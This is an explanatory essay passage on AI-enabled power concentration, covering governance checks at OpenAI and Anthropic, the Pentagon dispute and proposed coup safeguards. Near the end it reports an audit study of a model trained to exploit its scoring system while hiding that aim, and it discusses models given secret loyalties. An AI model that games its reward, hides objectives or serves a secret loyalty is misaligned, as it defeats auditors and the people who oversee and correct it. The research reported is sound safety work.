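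Suppose 10,000 people have such AI, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of using it to attempt a global catastrophe. The chance of at least one attempt is about 63%. If every attempt succeeds, the risk of catastrophe is far higher than Herd's 1–10% for a single ruler. If defences stop 99% of attempts, the risk falls to about 1%.

cousin_it is betting on the defences. A cure devised in one basement can stop a virus made in another, and police drones can shoot down an assassin's. Herd replies that there would have to be a defence against every kind of weapon, including those nobody has thought of yet. Otherwise only constant surveillance of everyone could prevent an attack, and whoever ran the surveillance would hold the concentrated power that sharing out AI was meant to avoid. Neither can show which way the balance will tip, and it may differ from weapon to weapon. *Preparing for the Intelligence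 Explosion* notes that building a swarm of drones is at present much cheaper than protecting against one, which supports Herd in that case. He has no objection to sharing weaker AI widely, and thinks it probably makes the world safer.

Power could be held by any number of people, from one ruler to everyone. Forethought estimates that the chance of a nearly ideal future is highest with roughly 10,000 to a million power holders, if they differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do.

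One benefit Forethought sees in having several power holders is that they could contradict each other as equals. A lone ruler would live among people who depended on the ruler for everything and would not dare to argue. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from moving from one power holder to between 10 and 100, but only if they spend time together instead of keeping to their own friends and flattering AIs.

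Larger numbers also make it likelier that someone unusually good is among them. In Forethought's model, most people care little about distant galaxies. A few devoted altruists would fill them with flourishing beings, and a few rivals want them for something incompatible. The altruists' share of those galaxies measures how well the future goes. If p is the proportion of power holders who are altruists, q the proportion who are rivals, and N the number of power holders, the expected share works out as:

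p / (p + q) × (1 − (1 − p − q)^N)

When p and q are both 1 in 10,000, the expected share is 0.01% with a single power holder, about 1% with 100, and about 43% with 10,000, close to the maximum of 50%. The share for a single power holder is so low partly because the model does not count making everyone on Earth healthy and rich, which is most of what Herd means by a good future.

Several power holders might also pay for things that none would buy alone. Suppose each of them values a dollar spent on some common good only as much as a tenth of a cent spent on their own projects. A lone ruler with those values would spend nothing on it. But if more than 1,000 of them agree to contribute a dollar each, each gets more than a dollar's worth of benefit.

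But each additional power holder might want to destroy everything. Forethought thinks it fairly unlikely that one person could do so while the others were watching. When it adds such people to the model of altruists and rivals, increasing the number of power holders helps only up to about 10,000. All of these totals depend on guesses, such as how common altruists are, which Forethought puts anywhere from one person in four to one in a million. The case for having several power holders rather than one is stronger, because it rests mostly on people's need for someone who can tell them they are wrong.

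Herd agrees that a small, cooperative group would probably be safer than one person. Suppose that one leader in 20 would rule horribly. If five independently picked leaders decide everything by majority vote, the chance that at least three are horrible is only about 0.1%, compared with 5% for a single ruler. That advantage shrinks if the leaders are alike, and Forethought acknowledges that people who seize power together are likely to be colleagues who already think the same way. A group drawn from both a government and an AI company would therefore do better than one drawn from either alone.

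It also matters whether the leaders share one AI or each have their own. Herd's earlier post, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, suggested that the world might survive a handful of superintelligent AIs under different governments, "but not indefinitely". cousin_it fears that if rulers compete, those who spend least on ordinary people will win. Cotton-Barratt is more hopeful about having several AI projects. They would compete to sell their services, which would strengthen everyone else, and they could punish any project that behaved badly, although they might collude instead.

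Sharing one AI would avoid an arms race, but the group would have to prevent any one member from taking over. The nine commanders who led Nicaragua's revolution eventually gave way to Daniel Ortega and his wife, and a dictator who replaces one colleague a year soon has no colleagues willing to object. Cotton-Barratt therefore thinks it especially important that no one person gains much control over who else holds power. 80,000 Hours warns that power-seeking people in authority might remove safeguards that become inconvenient. If the AI accepted orders only from a majority and refused to let any member expel the others, those rules could be much harder to break than a written constitution. The members would have to agree on them while each member could still be outvoted.

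## How good intentions and checks have held at leading AI companies

No AI company has held unchecked power. Courts, investors, rivals and employees have constrained all of them, so their history cannot show how their leaders would behave without those constraints. It offers only limited evidence about whether good intentions last. The founders of several companies announced good intentions and set up checks on themselves, then came under pressure to loosen those checks.

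### What OpenAI's founders feared in 2017

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit laboratory in 2015. Like the revolutionary parties, they promised to use a new kind of power for everyone's benefit. They hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at most kinds of work. Musk was afraid that Google's AI company, DeepMind, would build AGI first. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, he worried that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship".

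By 2017 OpenAI's founders were also worried about each other. They were discussing a for-profit company, and Musk wanted to be both its chief executive and a major shareholder. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* recounts a 20 September email in which Sutskever and Brockman told him that this could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want such control, but they wrote that his behaviour in the negotiations suggested otherwise. In the same email, they told Altman that his stated reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed and that they did not understand his real ones.

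Musk called the email "the final straw" and left OpenAI's board the following February. Altman admitted to one of Musk's associates that he had lost a lot of trust in Sutskever and Brockman.

The emails show that people building this technology took the danger of unchecked power seriously, at least when someone else might hold it. Musk worried about Hassabis having that power, and Sutskever and Brockman worried about Musk having it. The emails are weaker evidence of the writers' motives, because they were bargaining over shares and job titles at the time.

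DeepMind's founders also worried about who would control AGI. When they sold the company to Google in 2014, they made an ethics board a condition of the sale, but Google never revealed who sat on it. In 2021 Parmy Olson reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that the founders had spent years asking for a legal structure that would give DeepMind more independence, and that Google had ended the talks. Because Google owned the company and paid for its computers, the founders had little to bargain with.

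### OpenAI's limit on profit

OpenAI says its founders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for computing. That July, Sutskever estimated that AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware, an amount donations were unlikely to cover.

In 2019 OpenAI, a nonprofit, set up a company that could take investors' money but limited their profits. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. If an investor's share of the profits on $10 million came to $5 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $4 billion. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and most of the directors could not own a stake in it.

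OpenAI's cap on investors' returns was meant to apply if the company became richer than any before it, which is also when its leaders would be hardest to restrain. It would have made little difference if the company had been only moderately successful. OpenAI removed the cap in 2025, before it had ever taken effect.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Sutskever was one of the four directors who voted to remove him. Nearly all of the company's about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor. Altman returned four days later, and only one of the four directors kept a seat on the board.

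People still disagree about why the board acted. An independent review blamed a breakdown in trust rather than safety concerns (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). Several former directors have since testified that Altman misled them.

OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not keep him from returning. The employees had more power than the directors, because the company was worth little without its staff. Many employees also had money at stake, because they expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

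This complicates the hope that subordinates will act as a check on a leader. Some South Korean soldiers helped stop a president who had overreached, while OpenAI's staff helped a chief executive return after the board responsible for supervising him had fired him. The staff may have been right, if the board had misjudged him. But if AI had been doing their work, their threat to leave would have had no effect, and the outcome would have depended on whether the AI took orders from Altman or from the board.

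Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School think independent boards meant to protect a company's social mission can defeat their own purpose. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) describes their comparison with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would stop licensing its ice cream to an Israeli company. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever gave the Israeli company permanent rights to the brand, which the directors had wanted to prevent.

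Fried thinks OpenAI's directors failed in a similar way, because Altman stayed while the people most worried about safety left. The comparison covers very few companies, and nobody knows what OpenAI would have done with a more passive board. Sutskever later founded his own AI company without guardians of this kind.

### The 2025 restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh the public's interests alongside investors' profits. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the corporation and can appoint and remove all its directors. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's safety committee can block an AI model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety standards.

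OpenAI had earlier proposed that the nonprofit mainly give out grants and have little control over the business. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the final agreement offers stronger protection than that proposal. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, deserve much of the credit, and the founders' original promises had given them something to enforce.

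The new checks also have weaknesses. Nearly all of the foundation's directors sit on the board of the company they supervise, and Aprill warns that it is hard for them "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Fried says Altman selected the current board. The safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. But Altman, or someone acting for him, normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee must intervene to stop the release.

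Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued it, accusing it of betraying its founding purpose. According to Ruwitch (2026), he wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company, and OpenAI and Microsoft could have had to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, a jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury's role was only advisory, but the judge accepted its finding and dismissed the case. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

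The jury never ruled on whether OpenAI had broken its promises, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). But the case shows that a court can enforce a founding promise only if someone with the right to sue does so in time.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' votes

Several former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which the company published in 2023, explains why it wanted an unusual check on itself. Only shareholders can elect, remove or sue a company's directors, so directors have little reason to protect outsiders whom AI might harm. Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, which allowed its directors to consider those outsiders but gave the outsiders no way to make them do so.

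Anthropic therefore created a trust run by five people with no financial stake in the company. The trustees would choose a growing share of its directors, and a majority within four years. But Anthropic called the trust an experiment, and let a large enough majority of shareholders change it without the trustees' consent.

The trust's appointees became a majority of the board in April 2026, according to the business ethicist Ewan Kingston. By early October, one of the trust's four board seats was vacant, leaving three trust appointees and three other directors. The chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie, as an online writer explains in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

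Later that month, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Under the plan in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust would still choose a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders would jointly own a company holding a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, enough to outvote all other shareholders combined.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, adds that each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake in Anthropic and can do so without losing control. The special share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the special share, its votes follow those of the public shareholders.

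The founders wanted this arrangement partly to protect themselves from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. That protection makes sense if shareholders would demand profits at the expense of safety, but it also makes the founders very hard to remove.

The trust is a real but limited check. It chooses four of the seven directors and the founders' votes decide the other three, so the founders would need to win over only one of the trust's directors to have a majority. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Anthropic states in the filing that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. Kevin Frazier, a law professor quoted by Stokel-Walker, calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts" on their character and notes that the founders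 helped choose the first trustees.

Before Anthropic filed its S-1, Fried had praised the shareholders' power to end the company's trust because it would discourage trustees from going too far. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees join them. If he is right, the people the trust is supposed to restrain can remove it with their staff's help. That help would not be hard to get, since OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive in 2023.

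### Whether money or power caused the drift

OpenAI's leaders gave up the profit cap because they needed investors, whereas a leader corrupted by power would loosen a check because nobody could stop them. Fried points out that once OpenAI needed money, nobody was free to design the best structure for the company. Each change was the best its leaders could get investors to accept.

The need for money has grown since then. In 2017, Sutskever estimated that hardware would cost less than $10 billion, while Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at about $800 billion. He also reports that Anthropic will not slow its development of more capable AI unless the rest of the industry does too, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it cannot get AI to improve itself. Under such pressure, even sincere leaders may take risks they once promised to avoid.

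Altman's return is harder to classify. Employees and investors had financial reasons to want him back, but his return made him much harder to dismiss. Anthropic's special share is ambiguous too. Founders who give away most of their wealth but keep their votes seem to care more about control than money. That choice could reflect either a wish to protect their mission or enjoyment of control itself.

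A decisive advantage would end the pressure from competition. A leader who had cut corners on safety to keep up with rivals could stop, and a leader who had sold shares to pay for computers would no longer need investors. To that extent, the companies' record may make their leaders look less trustworthy than they would be with that advantage. But investors, customers and employees could influence these leaders only because the leaders needed them, and the record doesn't show what the leaders would do without that need.

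### What companies tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* prohibits the model itself from helping anyone, even Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI promised not to let anyone use them to erode participation in civic life. OpenAI's commitment depends more on the company keeping its word, because it concerns what the company will allow.

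Claude's instructions also depend on Anthropic. If the company's leaders behaved terribly, Anthropic wants Claude to stop helping them without deceiving them, sabotaging their work or resisting retraining. This lets people correct a mistaken AI, but it also means that leaders could respond to a refusal by training it away. The constitution applies only to Anthropic's main, generally available models, and the company has some specialised models that do not fully fit it.

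Outsiders can check some of this by asking a released model to help with an imaginary coup and seeing whether it refuses. But they cannot easily test a model that a company uses only internally, and a model with a secret loyalty might refuse everyone except the person it served.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested how well auditors could find a model's hidden aim. The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams could examine the model itself and its training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only talk to the model, as an ordinary customer would, and failed. The result is encouraging for audits with full access, but these researchers wanted the teams to have a fair chance, and a chief executive hiding a secret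 loyalty in a model would not.

### The US government and Anthropic

The leading AI actor could also be a state, or take orders from one. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War, wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans, and weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. It argued that the law did not yet account for what AI could learn from people's data, and that AI was not yet reliable enough to control such weapons.

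*Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* reports that the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, responded by sanctioning Anthropic under two laws meant to keep dangerous suppliers out of government systems. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said included similar limits. According to a timeline in *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a guide for investors, a federal court in California ruled on 27 August 2026 that the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk was unlawful retaliation.

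Anthropic kept to its limits even though it risked losing a lot of business, which is evidence that a company's stated principles can survive some pressure. But the government had a serious argument. Voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic, so it is not obvious that a company should be able to veto lawful defence decisions.

The dispute also shows how several centres of power can restrain one another. The company could refuse, the government could buy from another supplier, and a court could rule against the government. Competition made each company's refusal less effective. If only one company had been able to provide such AI, its refusal would have mattered much more, and the government would have had a stronger reason to take control of the company.

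### Safeguards against AI-enabled coups

Forethought proposes safeguards that would make companies and governments harder to misuse. Developers would train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to insert secret loyalties into other systems. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers, and no one person could command enough of it to stage a coup. Independent auditors would inspect the most capable models and the data and code used to train them.

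Refusals don't constrain an executive who can get a version of the model without them. Researchers routinely retrain models, and any retraining could remove the refusals. Forethought therefore suggests requiring several people's permission to use unrestricted models, splitting development among separate teams, and recording what each person asks the AI to do.

It also suggests taking a digital fingerprint of each finished model, a short code calculated from the model's data that would change if anyone altered the model. If several parties kept copies of the code, they could all detect tampering. But the fingerprint wouldn't reveal a secret loyalty added before the model was finished, so audits would also have to cover its training.

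Forethought wants several parties to have access to powerful AI, with the parties depending on what the AI can do. It would share AI that gives strategic advice widely, so that no one could out-plan everyone else. AI that finds security flaws would go first to the people who protect critical systems. AI that designs weapons would stay restricted, with several government bodies supervising its use. Sharing access would reduce the risk of a coup, but it would also give terrorists and foreign spies more chances to get hold of dangerous AI.

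These safeguards, and the checks the companies already have, depend on different people to enforce them:

| Check | Who enforces it | Whether it would bind after a decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A board or trust | Directors, with the support of courts and staff | Only if the AI obeyed the board over the chief executive |
| Threats to resign | Employees | No, once AI could do their work |
| Need for money | Investors and customers | No, once the company could supply itself |
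| Laws and court orders | Judges, police and ultimately soldiers | No, if the leader could overpower them |
| Rules trained into the AI | The AI itself | Yes, until somebody retrained or replaced it |
| Audits for secret loyalties | Independent experts | No, if the leader could shut them out |
| Shared access to AI | Other parties with comparable AI | No, if one party had pulled far ahead |

Most of these checks could help prevent anyone from gaining a decisive advantage, but they could not restrain someone who already had one. Rules trained into the AI are the main exception. If every system a leader relied on refused to help seize power, the leader's advantage would be much smaller than it seemed. The rules would last longer if retraining the AI required the agreement of several independent parties, and if the AI would not help anyone bypass that requirement. But these protections would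 also make it harder to correct an AI whose rules turned out to be wrong.

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes on the way to seizing power. But it argues that some, such as government oversight, are beyond any one company leader's control, and that a leader who never sees a clear opportunity may never think of trying. It also argues that even the most powerful people have a reason to accept strong safeguards now, because none of them can yet be sure of ending up in control.
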